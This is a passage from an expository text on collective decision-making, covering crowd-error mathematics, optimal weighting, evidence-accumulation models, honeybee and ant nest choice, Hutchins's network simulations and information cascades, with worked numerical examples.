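The equation does not prove that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate, because a change that adds diversity usually changes the average error as well. If the third person had said 180 instead of 150, diversity would have more than doubled, to 1,867. But the average squared error would have risen even more, to 2,267, and the crowd's squared error would have gone up from 100 to 400. By contrast, a fourth person who said 70 would have brought the mean to exactly 100, because that estimate, though poor, is too low and the crowd's was too high. A different opinion is therefore useful when it offsets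 the errors the group already makes, even if it is not very accurate.

### Giving more weight to better judges

A plain average gives all judges equal weight, which can lose accuracy if some are better than others. Suppose two judges make independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 20. The average of their estimates has variance (100 + 400)/4 = 125, or a standard deviation of about 11, so the first judge would do better alone.

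The best weighted average weights each judge in proportion to 1/σ². The two judges' weights are then in the ratio of 1/100 to 1/400, which gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the typical error falls to about 9. Including even the worse judge therefore improves the estimate, as long as the weight is right.

There is a similar rule for independent votes between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. A voter who is right with probability p should get the weight

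log[p/(1 − p)]

With natural logarithms, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the less accurate voters to outvote one of the more accurate. Someone who is right only 40 per cent of the time gets a negative weight, so the group should count that vote for the other side. The group adds up the weighted votes and compares the total with a threshold, as the simple model of a neuron does with its inputs.

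Bose, Reina and Marshall (2017), in *Collective decision-making*, note that groups can weight their members by confidence as well as by known accuracy. Confidence is useful because it can change from one case to the next, and even a good judge sometimes has a poor view of the evidence.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested how well pairs of people combine uncertain judgements. Both members saw two displays in quick succession, each for 85 milliseconds. Each display showed six striped patches in a circle, and in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display that seemed to contain the higher-contrast patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. In most of the experiments they then learned which answer was correct.

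The researchers measured the sensitivity s of each person and of each pair, which is inversely proportional to the noise in their judgements. If two people could pass on everything they had perceived, including how noisy it was, they could apply the optimal rule and reach a joint sensitivity of

√(s₁² + s₂²)

This is never lower than the sensitivity of the better member. It also describes roughly how one brain combines sight and touch. But if people can communicate only how confident they are, the best they can reach is

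(s₁ + s₂)/√2

When the two people are equally sensitive, the formulas agree, and the pair is 41 per cent more sensitive than either person alone. When they are very unequal, the second formula gives the pair a lower sensitivity than the first does. If one person has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the second formula gives 0.92. Under this formula, the pair does worse than its better member whenever the weaker one has less than √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of the better one's sensitivity.

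This happens because confidence mixes the strength of what someone saw with the reliability of their eyesight. Suppose one observer has a reading of +1 with noise of 1 and the other has −6 with noise of 4, where positive readings favour the second display. Dividing each reading by its noise gives confidences of +1 and −1.5, so the pair follows the second observer. The optimal rule divides by the noise squared, which gives +1 and −0.375, so the pair should have followed the first observer.

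The results fitted the confidence formula. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar sensitivities did better than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one or both people's displays on some trials. Pairs still gained when both had the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one had it. When one member had less than 40 per cent of the other's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the better member. Fourteen further pairs could exchange only their choices, and they did no better than their better members. Another 11 pairs talked and did gain, even though they never learned the correct answers.

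In a later experiment, Bahrami and colleagues gave people a chance to learn that their partner saw badly. They gave the noise to the same person throughout and told both members after every trial who had been right. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better members. Another 15 pairs showed their confidence without talking, by moving a marker along a line, and they did no worse than their better members. The researchers suggest that people in conversation treat each other as equally reliable, perhaps out of politeness or because the weaker partner wants to contribute. When both people saw equally well, though, talking produced a clear gain and the marker alone at most a slight one.

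All the participants in these later experiments were men who already knew their partners. The task took a fraction of a second and had a definite answer, whereas a committee with weeks to examine a problem can learn more about its members' reliability. But the threshold doesn't seem to depend on conversation. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* reports the same threshold in pairs who communicated by touch. Fourteen pairs above it outperformed their better member, and five pairs below it did worse than theirs.

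Some of the gain from combining judgements needs no communication. *Does interaction matter?* describes earlier work in which taking the more confident of two people's answers was more accurate than relying on either person alone. This works only when the more confident person is also more likely to be right. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports the psychologist Asher Koriat's finding that pairs keep relying on confidence even when it is misleading, and then do worse than individuals. Trick questions have this effect because the people who fall for them can feel especially sure of their answers.

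### Why a small group can beat a large one

The variance formula implies that adding judges with correlated errors helps little but does no harm, whereas in a vote it can make the decision worse. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, modelled animals that choose between two options, such as two patches of food. Each animal follows either a private cue, such as a faint smell, which it samples independently, or a shared cue, such as a landmark, which looks the same to all of them. The group goes with the majority.

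Suppose that each animal follows a private cue with probability 0.75 and otherwise follows the shared cue, a landmark, and that each cue is right 60 per cent of the time. In a very large group, 45 per cent of the animals follow a private cue that is right, 30 per cent follow a private cue that is wrong, and 25 per cent follow the landmark. So 70 per cent of the animals choose correctly when the landmark is right, but only 45 per cent do when it is wrong. Although only a quarter of the animals follow the landmark, the majority is right only when the landmark is, which is 60 per cent of the time, no more often than one animal alone.

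A group of 21 does better, reaching a correct majority about 71 per cent of the time overall. When the landmark is right, the majority is correct 97 per cent of the time, nearly as often as in a huge group. When the landmark is wrong, each animal still has a 45 per cent chance of being right, and a group this small reaches a correct majority by chance 32 per cent of the time. With 101 animals, correct majorities become rarer when the landmark is wrong, and overall accuracy falls to 66 per cent.

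A larger group is always better only if more than half of its members can expect to receive correct private information. If p is the probability of following the private cue and r is that cue's reliability, this means

p × r > ½

In the example, 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is below 0.5. The example also breaks the condition in the more modest jury theorem, because the animals face cases in which each has a 45 per cent chance of being right but no matching cases at 55 per cent. This is why the jury theorem favours large crowds while the model of animal groups often favours small ones.

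When Kao and Couzin varied the reliability of both cues and how often the animals used each, larger groups were always better in 31 per cent of the combinations. The share rose to 50 per cent when the animals always followed the more reliable cue, and fell to 18 per cent when they used each cue in proportion to its reliability. These percentages count all combinations equally, so they don't measure how common such situations are in nature. The animals in the model could not tell which cue they shared. If they could, they might learn to rely more on the private one, but Kao and Couzin knew of no evidence that real animals can do this.

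People can ask each other where they got their information. If a manager learns that ten analysts have all read the same report, she can count it as one piece of evidence. A large group's structure can also limit the influence of a shared cue. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* examines groups made up of smaller subgroups. Some information is lost between the subgroups, so a large group decides as if it had fewer members. This can make it more accurate when many members rely on the same cue.

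## Gathering evidence until a threshold is reached

Visitors to the Plymouth show each guessed the weight of the ox once, and Galton examined the guesses when they were all in. Brains and swarms usually have to choose while evidence is still arriving, as when a monkey watches moving dots or a swarm's scouts are still searching, so they must decide when to stop as well as what to choose. Evidence accumulation settles both with one rule: the decision-maker adds up the noisy evidence for each option over time and chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold.

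### The sequential test

Suppose scouts come back one at a time and report which of two sites is better. Each report is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the two sites are equally likely to be the better one before any reports arrive. A scout is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to report for site A when A is better as when B is, so each report for A multiplies the odds on A by 1.5. Each report for B divides them by 1.5. Opposite reports cancel, so the odds depend only on how many more reports one site has than the other. Four reports for A and none for B give odds on A of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and so do fourteen for A and ten for B.

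A group can therefore wait until one site leads by a set number of reports and then choose it. With a required lead of 4, the odds that the choice is right are about 5 to 1, so the group is right about 84 per cent of the time. The better site's lead grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per report. When the group stops, that lead is +4 in 83.5 per cent of cases and −4 in the other 16.5 per cent, which averages 2.68. The decision therefore takes an average of 2.68/0.2, or about 13 reports. A required lead of 8 raises the accuracy to about 96 per cent but takes about 37 reports.

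| Required lead | Accuracy | Average number of reports | Size of a single vote with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 13 | 23 |
| 8 | 96% | 37 | 77 |
| 12 | 99% | 59 | 145 |

The last column shows how many reports a group would need if it chose the number in advance and then followed the majority. Such a group keeps collecting reports even when the early ones point strongly one way, and it stops at the chosen number even when the reports are evenly divided.

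Waiting for a lead is a simple case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statisticians George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In general, each observation x adds

log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

to a running total, where p₁(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of that observation under the two hypotheses. For the scouts this is plus or minus log 1.5, which is also the weight that a voter with 60 per cent accuracy gets in the best weighted vote. The test ends when the total passes an upper or a lower limit. According to Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *How a biological decision network can implement a statistically optimal test*, no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

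The best height for the limits depends on how much is lost through delay and mistakes. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues proved that an animal trying to maximise its rewards per unit of time always has a best compromise between speed and accuracy. Suppose it gets one reward for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one, and has to wait between choices. The longer the wait, the more careful it should be. If the wait lasts as long as 20 reports, the best lead is only 2, and the animal is right 69 per cent of the time. If the wait lasts as long as 100 reports, the best lead is 5, and the animal is right 88 per cent of the time.

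Evidence often arrives as a continuous stream rather than as separate reports. The running total x then follows the drift-diffusion model:

dx = A·dt + c·dW

The drift A is the average rate at which evidence favours the correct option, and c·dW is random noise of strength c. When most of the dots move the same way, A is large and x moves almost straight to the correct threshold. When the motion is weak, x wanders, takes longer to reach a threshold and sometimes reaches the wrong one. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models of choices between two options and found that all but one can be reduced to this equation.

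### Leak and inhibition

A running total that goes up for one option and down for the other is easy to write down, but neurons that favour leftward and rightward movement are separate cells. In the Usher–McClelland model, two populations of neurons with activities y₁ and y₂ each collect evidence for one option:

dy₁/dt = I₁ − k·y₁ − w·y₂ + noise

dy₂/dt = I₂ − k·y₂ − w·y₁ + noise

I₁ and I₂ are the incoming evidence. The leak k makes each population's activity fade, and w is how strongly each population inhibits the other. The population whose activity first reaches the threshold Z determines the choice. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* points out that a model with a separate total for each option extends naturally to choices among three or more.

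Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(y₁ − y₂)/dt = (I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)(y₁ − y₂) + noise

If w = k, the middle term vanishes and the difference in activity adds up the difference in evidence, as in the drift-diffusion model. Bogacz and colleagues show that the network then carries out the optimal test. The sum of the two activities also has to settle quickly, which it does when leak and inhibition are both fairly strong. Once the sum is steady at S, y₁ reaches Z exactly when the difference reaches 2Z − S, so a threshold on one population works as a threshold on the difference.

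An example with I₁ = 2, I₂ = 1 and no noise shows what goes wrong otherwise. With k = 1.5 and w = 0.5, the difference levels off at 1 however long the evidence continues, because old evidence leaks away as fast as new evidence comes in. With k = 0.5 and w = 1.5, any difference amplifies itself, so a few moments of misleading evidence at the start can decide the outcome. Mutual inhibition also lets the network cancel noise that the two populations share.

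Recordings from monkeys fit this picture well. In the moving-dots task, neurons in the visual area MT respond to motion in their preferred direction. When the dots drift left, cells that prefer leftward motion fire more on average than cells that prefer rightward motion, but both fluctuate so much that a decision based on any one moment would often be wrong. Neurons in LIP, an area involved in controlling eye movements, seem to add up what MT sends them. After about half a second, their activity indicates the direction much more reliably. Holmes, Shea-Brown and colleagues report in *Optimal Decisions* that in certain groups of neurons the firing rate climbs to a fixed level just before the eyes move.

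Such recordings show that the activity follows the expected course, but they don't prove that the recorded cells make the decision, since cells that only receive a copy of the total would show the same activity. The mathematics doesn't prove that real circuits have equal leak and inhibition either. Bogacz and colleagues assume that evolution favoured efficient decisions, and they acknowledge that this approach may not reveal the brain's true network.

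### How a swarm chooses a nest

In late spring, a honeybee colony that has grown large enough divides. The old queen leaves with thousands of workers, which hang in a cluster near the hive while several hundred of the oldest bees search for a new nest cavity. A scout that finds one inspects it, returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster, repeating a short run whose angle and length indicate the direction and distance of the site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Because scouts advertise better sites more actively, support for those sites tends to grow faster. The number of scouts supporting a site corresponds to the firing rate in LIP.

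When one site has a quorum, the scouts that support it start making a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm then takes off. The quorum is a threshold in the same sense as Z. Unlike eyes, which can only point in one direction, a swarm can break apart in the air if its scouts still disagree, and this is a problem because it has only one queen.

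Seeley's team was the first to show that swarms also have an equivalent of mutual inhibition. Foraging bees were already known to use a "stop signal", in which a bee vibrates for a fraction of a second while butting a dancer with her head. Bees that have met an attacker at a food source give this signal to nestmates advertising the same place. The team filmed 40 scouts dancing for nest sites, and 23 received stop signals, 109 in all. A single signal rarely stopped a dancer immediately, but dancers usually stopped within about half a minute of the first one.

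That could be a coincidence if stop signals and the ends of dances both become more likely as time passes. In that case, long dances should have received plenty of signals halfway through. But in another 109 dances, with 525 signals, the signals were concentrated near the end even when the dance was long, so they probably caused the dancers to stop.

To find out which scouts stop which dancers, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities and offered each two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the rival box and only 24 from scouts of their own. The experiment covered just two swarms, but the rival signals came from at least 46 different bees and the others from at least 14, so the pattern does not depend on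 a handful of individuals. This suppression of one option's supporters by those of another is called cross-inhibition.

After piping began, dancers received 185 signals from rivals and 210 from their own side, about what one would expect if the signallers no longer distinguished between dancers for the two boxes. At that stage all dancing is a distraction, because the scouts need to be with the swarm when it leaves. In two further swarms with only one box, used as a check, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals before the decision, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. It is unknown how a scout recognises a dancer for the other site, but she may read the location from the dance or notice a different smell.

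Bees do not always need such knowledge to give stop signals. Borofsky and colleagues applied a model of neural firing rates to stop signals in a foraging hive and concluded that the bees giving them probably did not know that the food had changed. In foraging, the signals act more like a general brake than a way for supporters of different sites to oppose each other.

### Breaking a tie

Two equally good boxes are a hard test for a swarm, since no amount of evidence can show which is better. Seeley's team modelled three ways scouts might influence their rivals. In the first model, scouts converted rivals directly to their own box. In the second, they gave stop signals to every dancer they met, and in the third, only to dancers for the other box. If scouts had even a slight tendency to lose interest, the first two models got stuck with equal support for both boxes. The third also got stuck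 if stop signals were rare, but above a critical rate of signalling the tie became unstable and the swarm settled on one box at random.

Stop signals help the leading side even though both sides use them. Suppose 60 scouts support A and 40 support B. Encounters between the two sides silence about as many of A's dancers as B's. But silenced scouts can be recruited again, and 60 dancers recruit more of them than 40 do, so A regains more scouts than it loses to the signals. Scouts also lose interest on their own, and most of these come from the larger side, which reduces its lead. Frequent stop signals keep enough scouts available for A's advantage in recruitment to outweigh this loss.

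Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, worked out how the critical rate depends on the quality v of two equal sites. In their model scouts discover and recruit to a site at rate v and abandon it at rate 1/v. The tie breaks when the rate of stop signals exceeds

4v³/(v² − 1)²

The critical rate is about 3.6 for two sites of quality 2 and about 0.9 for two sites of quality 5. A swarm with a rate of 2 would therefore pick one of the two good sites at random but remain undecided between the two poor ones. This indecision is useful because uncommitted scouts keep exploring. In one simulation, the swarm stayed tied between two poor sites until scouts found a better third site, which it then chose.

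While a swarm waits, it uses up the honey it took from the hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that a swarm could gradually increase its stop signalling until even a poor site becomes acceptable. This strategy would be sensible and is possible in their model, but they did not observe it in bees.

The swarm model also raises the question of whether brains respond to the strength of the options as well as the difference between them. In the drift-diffusion model only the difference matters, so two bright lights should take as long to compare as two dim ones with the same difference. Bose and colleagues describe experiments by Teodorescu and co-workers in which people responded faster when both signals were stronger, even when the difference or the ratio between them stayed the same. Humans and monkeys showed a similar effect when the options were equal. Bose and colleagues therefore propose that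 many decisions trade speed against value as well as against accuracy. Value matters to a colony because it has to live in the nest it chooses, whereas a monkey in the dots task gets the same reward for every correct answer.

### When a colony's procedure is optimal

Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, analysed models of house-hunting insects using the mathematics that had identified the best settings for the Usher–McClelland model. They found that a colony could also come close to the statistically optimal test, provided that the populations of scouts compete directly, with scouts for one site switching straight to the other without first becoming uncommitted. The difference between the two populations can then behave like the running total in the drift-diffusion model.

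Bees do not appear to switch directly between sites, because a stop signal makes a dancer give up rather than switch to the other site. Hogan, Schlegel and colleagues, in *The statistical physics of decision-making in insect colonies*, wrote that optimality theory predicted direct switching to be crucial, and set out to compare the prediction with experiments. In simulations by Seeley's team, direct switching also got stuck between two identical boxes. The best procedure for telling a better site from a worse one can thus be a bad one for choosing between equal sites. In the model with stop signals, Pais and colleagues found a trade-off between speed and accuracy that resembled the optimal one but did not reach it with the settings they tried.

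The optimal test also assumes that evidence about both options arrives at a steady rate. The dots on a screen meet this condition, but a swarm has to find its options first, and a site discovered in the morning may have fifty supporters before any scout has seen a better one. The project description in UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects* lists this as a difference between colonies and neural models, but adds that brains face the same problem when they decide where to look. A colony may also need a procedure that works fairly well in many conditions more than one that is perfect in a few. Marshall and Reina (2024) accept that this need for robustness can limit how close animals come to optimality in the narrow sense.

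### Laws of perception

Reina's team extended the swarm model to any number of sites. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, the proportion xᵢ of scouts committed to site i changes as

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼβⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

where xᵤ is the proportion still uncommitted and the sum runs over the rival sites j. The four terms stand for discovery, abandonment, recruitment by dancing and stop signals from rivals. For a site of quality v, the rate of discovery is kv and that of abandonment k/v, while scouts recruit and send stop signals at rate hv. The constants k and h set how much scouts rely on individual exploration and on signalling.

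Suppose site A has quality 2 and site B quality 1, with k = 0.1 and h = 1. If 35 per cent of the scouts support A, 25 per cent support B and 40 per cent are uncommitted, the equation gives

A: 0.08 − 0.0175 + 0.28 − 0.0875 = 0.255

B: 0.04 − 0.025 + 0.1 − 0.175 = −0.06

Support for A is growing quickly. B still attracts new scouts, but stop signals from A's supporters make it lose more scouts than it gains.

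The researchers simulated swarms of a few hundred bees and compared the results with three laws from the psychology of perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the amount being compared, so someone who can just tell 10 grams from 11 can just tell 20 grams from about 22. The simulated swarms followed this law when comparing nest quality. They also decided faster when all the sites were better, which matches Piéron's law that people react faster to stronger stimuli.

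The third comparison, with the Hick–Hyman law, is looser. Under this law, reaction time rises in proportion to the information a person must process, which in the classic experiments grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Going from two options to four therefore adds as much time as going from four to eight. In the simulated swarms, decision time rose exponentially with the number of sites. The researchers count this as agreement because they assume that the processing needed to find the best site also grows exponentially with the number of sites. But if information can be measured this freely, the law rules out few results. The researchers also note that a swarm would rarely find many equally excellent sites at once.

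All three results are predictions of a model and hold only for the rates the researchers chose. Nobody had yet confirmed them in real swarms. The only earlier test the team knew of, in the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis*, did not find Weber's law. Reina's team suggest that rock ants may be under less pressure to get the first decision right, since their colonies often split between similar nests and reunite later. This explanation may be correct, but it makes the prediction harder to refute. Even a positive result would not show that colonies are especially like brains, because slime moulds, which have no neurons, also obey Weber's law.

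In the simulations, when scouts rely more on signals than on their own exploration, the swarm decides faster but becomes worse at telling similar sites apart, because the first sites that scouts happen to find gain support too quickly. Smaller swarms are also worse at this, because chance has more influence when there are fewer bees. An earlier analysis, *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (Reina, Marshall and colleagues, 2016), found that the balance between exploring and signalling becomes the key quantity once there are more than two sites. Models with only two sites had made the stop signal look most important.

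### Colonies and lone ants

Researchers can give the same problem to an ant colony and to a single ant, which they cannot do with a brain and one of its neurons. When a *Temnothorax* colony loses its nest, scouts search for another. A scout that accepts a site leads nestmates there one at a time, which is called tandem running. Once enough ants are at the site, a threshold known as a quorum, scouts switch to carrying nestmates, which is much faster. *Quorum sensing recruitment and collective decision making* explains that the quorum helps because most of the colony moves only after a good number of ants have each found the site acceptable, although few of them have seen any other.

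Individual scouts may follow a very simple rule. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, simulated ants that accept any nest above their own quality threshold and otherwise keep searching, with no memory of earlier nests. At each visit, an ant had a 76 per cent chance of accepting a good nest and a 24 per cent chance of accepting a poor one. If ants are equally likely to visit either nest next, 76 per cent end up at the good one without comparing the two. The simulations also reproduced the behaviour of real ants that had a poor nest 30 centimetres away and a good one 120 centimetres away. Most ants that found the good nest first stayed there, while those that found the poor one first often moved on.

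Researchers disagree about how much individual ants compare sites. Mallon, Pratt and Franks, in *Individual and collective decision-making during nest site selection*, reported that ants could visit both sites and choose the better one. But an ant that judged each site against a fixed standard, without remembering the other, would often appear to do the same. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* points out that if single workers can make the choices that colonies make, a colony's choice might come from one or a few well-informed ants. According to UKRI, electronic tags have since shown that a competent minority makes most of the decisions during a move. Decision-making in a colony may therefore be less evenly distributed than the equations for a swarm suggest.

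Colonies cope with more options than lone ants do. When offered one good and one poor nest, a lone *Temnothorax rugatulus* usually picks the good one. When there are four of each, its choices are much closer to random, an effect called choice overload. Colonies choose equally well in both cases. Sasaki and colleagues explain that each ant in a colony assesses only a few of the nests, while a lone ant has to visit many.

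Their timing experiment, in which lone ants seemed to compare nests directly and colonies to evaluate them in parallel, supports this explanation. Colonies moved faster with two nests than with one, as expected if each nest gathers support separately and the first to reach the quorum wins. Such a race shortens the average time, just as the lower of two dice averages about 2.5 while a single die averages 3.5. It should save the most time when the worse nest wins, since that nest can win only by being unusually quick. Colonies showed that pattern too, although they chose the worse nest only 18 per cent of the time. Neither model fitted every comparison, and some of the differences were barely significant.

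If these colonies are running a race, they choose differently from honeybees. Cross-inhibition between scouts should make decisions slower when there are more options, and Sasaki and colleagues found no sign of this. *Temnothorax* ants can mark a bad nest with a deterrent scent, but nobody knows whether they normally use it when choosing. We therefore can't assume that other social insects match the Usher–McClelland model as closely as honeybee swarms do.

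However, recruitment also amplifies early mistakes, so lone ants can outdo colonies when two nests are easy to tell apart. It can also mislead colonies when a nest's quality varies. *The effect of social information on the collective choices of ant colonies* describes colonies that consistently chose a nest that alternated between good and bad over one that was always mediocre, even when the first was good only a quarter of the time. In earlier experiments, where colonies recruited less, they judged such nests accurately.

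### Does the same thing happen in human groups?

Marshall said in the University of Bristol's *Ants on the brain* that the shared framework for brains and colonies should also apply to humans. Psychologists have long fitted random-walk and diffusion models to people's reaction times and errors, which strongly supports his claim for individuals, but there is little evidence for groups of people.

The best-supported parallel is the quorum. A single lookout who becomes quicker to raise the alarm will catch more real dangers but also give more false alarms. Bose and colleagues cite work by Max Wolf and others showing that a group with a quorum can catch more real dangers and give fewer false alarms. Suppose each of 15 people raises the alarm 70 per cent of the time when there is a real danger and 30 per cent of the time when there is none. If they judge independently and the group reacts only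 when at least 8 of them raise the alarm, it reacts 95 per cent of the time when there is a real danger and 5 per cent of the time when there is none. This supports the value of pooling judgements, but because the alarms are counted at a single moment, it leaves open whether groups of people build up evidence over time as neurons and bees do.

A jury that deliberates until ten of its twelve members agree looks more like an accumulator. It has a threshold, support for each side rises and falls, and it can end in deadlock. But jurors exchange reasons as well as support, whereas a bee cannot explain to a rival what is wrong with the rival's nest cavity. One juror who spots a contradiction in the evidence may quickly change the other eleven jurors' minds, so the number of supporters can be a poor measure of how much evidence the jury has gathered.

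People can also adopt a sequential procedure on purpose. Some medical trials stop early if the results favour one treatment strongly enough, under rules that statisticians set beforehand. UKRI records that the company Unanimous AI drew on the bee research when it developed a tool for pooling people's opinions. These cases show that human groups can use the method, but not that they do so spontaneously.

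Better performance by larger groups would not show that a group gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. Bose and colleagues warn that large shoals of fish may decide well just because they are more likely to contain a good decision-maker whom the others follow, and the same could be true of a committee. A better test would vary the majority a group needs while its members receive evidence bit by bit. If the group is accumulating evidence, requiring a larger majority should make it slower and more accurate by predictable amounts, and weaker evidence should slow it further. If one well-informed member is really deciding, the group's accuracy should depend mainly on who its members are.

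## How communication helps or harms a group's judgement

The visitors who guessed the weight of Galton's ox wrote down their answers separately, whereas scout bees influence each other throughout their search. Goldstone and Gureckis (2009), in *Collective Behavior*, point out that the usual examples of wise crowds involve no interaction. Interaction can amplify wrong information and set off bubbles in which everyone predicts everyone else's reactions instead of the true value, so many people see it as a danger, but without it a good idea cannot spread through the group. Its effect on the group's judgement depends on when members hear from each other, whom they hear from, and whether they pass on evidence or only conclusions.

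### Hutchins's simulated communities

More communication can make a group's judgement worse, according to a simulation in Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). The simulation represents each person as a small neural network whose nodes stand for hypotheses about a situation, such as whether a ship ahead is approaching or moving away. Hypotheses that fit together excite each other and those that conflict inhibit each other, until the network settles on a consistent set, which is its interpretation. Something similar happens when people look at a line drawing of a wire cube, which they can see in either of two orientations but not a mixture.

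Even a lone network shows confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's first interpretation. Once the network has settled on an interpretation, its active nodes suppress the nodes for the rival interpretation, and contrary evidence has to overcome this suppression. But networks with different connections, evidence or starting activity often settle on different interpretations, so a community of isolated networks still explores several possibilities.

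Hutchins then let activity in one network affect activity in the others, and called the strength of this influence "persuasiveness". When he restarted the same community with higher and higher persuasiveness, the networks moved quickly in groups to one interpretation or the other, then responded only slightly to further evidence.

A simplified sum shows why. Suppose a network has settled on interpretation A, its own connections contribute 0.6 in favour of A, and new evidence contributes 1 against it. On its own, the network would give up A, because the total is −0.4. If five neighbours that also hold A contribute 0.1 each, the total rises to +0.1 and the network keeps A. Even if the neighbours have received the same contrary evidence, they keep A for the same reason.

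The timing of communication also affects a group's judgement. Smart, Sycara and Richardson explain in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model* that networks in contact from the start are under pressure to find a shared interpretation, so they give too little weight to outside evidence. The community then usually shows more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks do. Hutchins applied this to Isaac Asimov's idea of a "megamind" and concluded that it would be more prone to confirmation bias than any individual.

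Hutchins thought that real people could "perhaps" communicate richly enough for this to happen, and cited a study by Buckhout in which groups of witnesses agreed on a joint description of a suspect. The joint descriptions were more complete than individual ones, but also contained more incorrect and stereotyped details.

A group's decision depends partly on who communicates with whom. In one version of the simulation, a single network decided for the whole group. When all the other networks sent input to it but not to each other, it followed the weight of their evidence and could even switch interpretations. Without that input, the others' search had no effect on the decision. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which someone in the group reached the correct interpretation, but it never got to the person in charge.

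Less communication also has a drawback, because a group with many interpretations may never act on any of them. Hutchins suggests that chronic indecision may sometimes be worse than occasionally committing to a mistake. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) describes a similar problem in a model of people exchanging arguments. Groups whose members were less biased towards their existing views took longer to decide and could remain undecided for a long time.

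These results come from simulations, and their relevance to real groups is open to dispute. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a critical review of Hutchins's book, Shalizi wrote that the network models "do nothing for the argument". In *Talking Nets*, Van Overwalle and Heylighen object that the connections in Hutchins's networks never change with experience. In their own model, listeners gradually put more trust in information that fits what they already believe. Hutchins's simulation still shows that simple units can become less accurate by communicating more, even when none of them lies or miscalculates.

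Van Overwalle and Heylighen also note that psychologists have often found members of real groups failing to share what only they know. Suppose three doctors all know about two symptoms that suggest disease X, and each also knows about a different symptom that suggests disease Y. Together they know about three symptoms for Y and two for X. If they talk mainly about the symptoms they all know about, they will agree on X, and the discussion will make them more confident in it.

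### Information cascades

People often see what others have chosen without learning why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even perfectly rational people can then make the same mistake by copying each other. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any evidence a person could have of her own, so she copies them whatever her evidence is.

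Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B, one of which is better. Each has a private signal, such as a friend's tip, that is right two times in three. The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he goes to the same restaurant. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume he follows his own signal. Either way, the first two people's choices reveal their signals.

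If both chose A, the third person should choose A too. Even if her own signal favours B, she has two signals for A against one for B, so the odds on A are still 2 to 1. The fourth person therefore can't learn anything about her signal from her choice. He and everyone after him face the same situation she did.

The first two signals are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they cancel and the next two people start afresh. Correct cascades are thus four times as common as wrong ones, and one group in five ends up in a wrong cascade, however large it is. (In the original model, people with balanced evidence toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven.)

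This is the same as a sequential test that stops at a lead of 2. It stops after an average of 3.6 signals, so even a group of a thousand uses no more evidence than that. If 101 people with such signals voted privately, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet nobody in the cascade has a selfish reason to behave differently, because people who join it are right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who follow their own signals.

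Cascades are also fragile, because even after a thousand people have chosen A, the evidence in its favour is still worth only two signals. If two people publicly revealed signals for B, the odds would be even again and the next person would follow her own signal.

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They used two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark, the other two dark balls and one light, and threw a die to choose between them. Six participants took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought was in use. They earned money for correct answers. A single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three, as in the restaurant example. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

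Some participants departed from the theory by sticking to their own draw when they should have joined the others. Their mistake helped those who came later, because their announcements still conveyed what they had drawn. Honeybees have a more reliable safeguard, because scouts inspect a site before dancing for it, so each new dancer adds evidence of her own.

How far a belief spreads also depends on how much credit people give their neighbours. In *Collective Cognition*, Smart, Huynh and colleagues describe simulations by Glinton and co-workers in which a few agents receive noisy sensor readings and the rest hear only from other agents. Each agent announces a belief once its confidence passes a threshold. When agents give their neighbours little credit, beliefs hardly spread. When they give a lot, one neighbour is enough to persuade them and large cascades are common. At intermediate levels,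 most cascades are small but a few spread through the whole network. A trivial piece of news can start one of these large cascades if many agents are already close to the threshold. In one illustration, several agents have a confidence of 0.79 and the threshold is 0.80, so a single extra reading ends up changing every agent's belief.

### Repeated averaging

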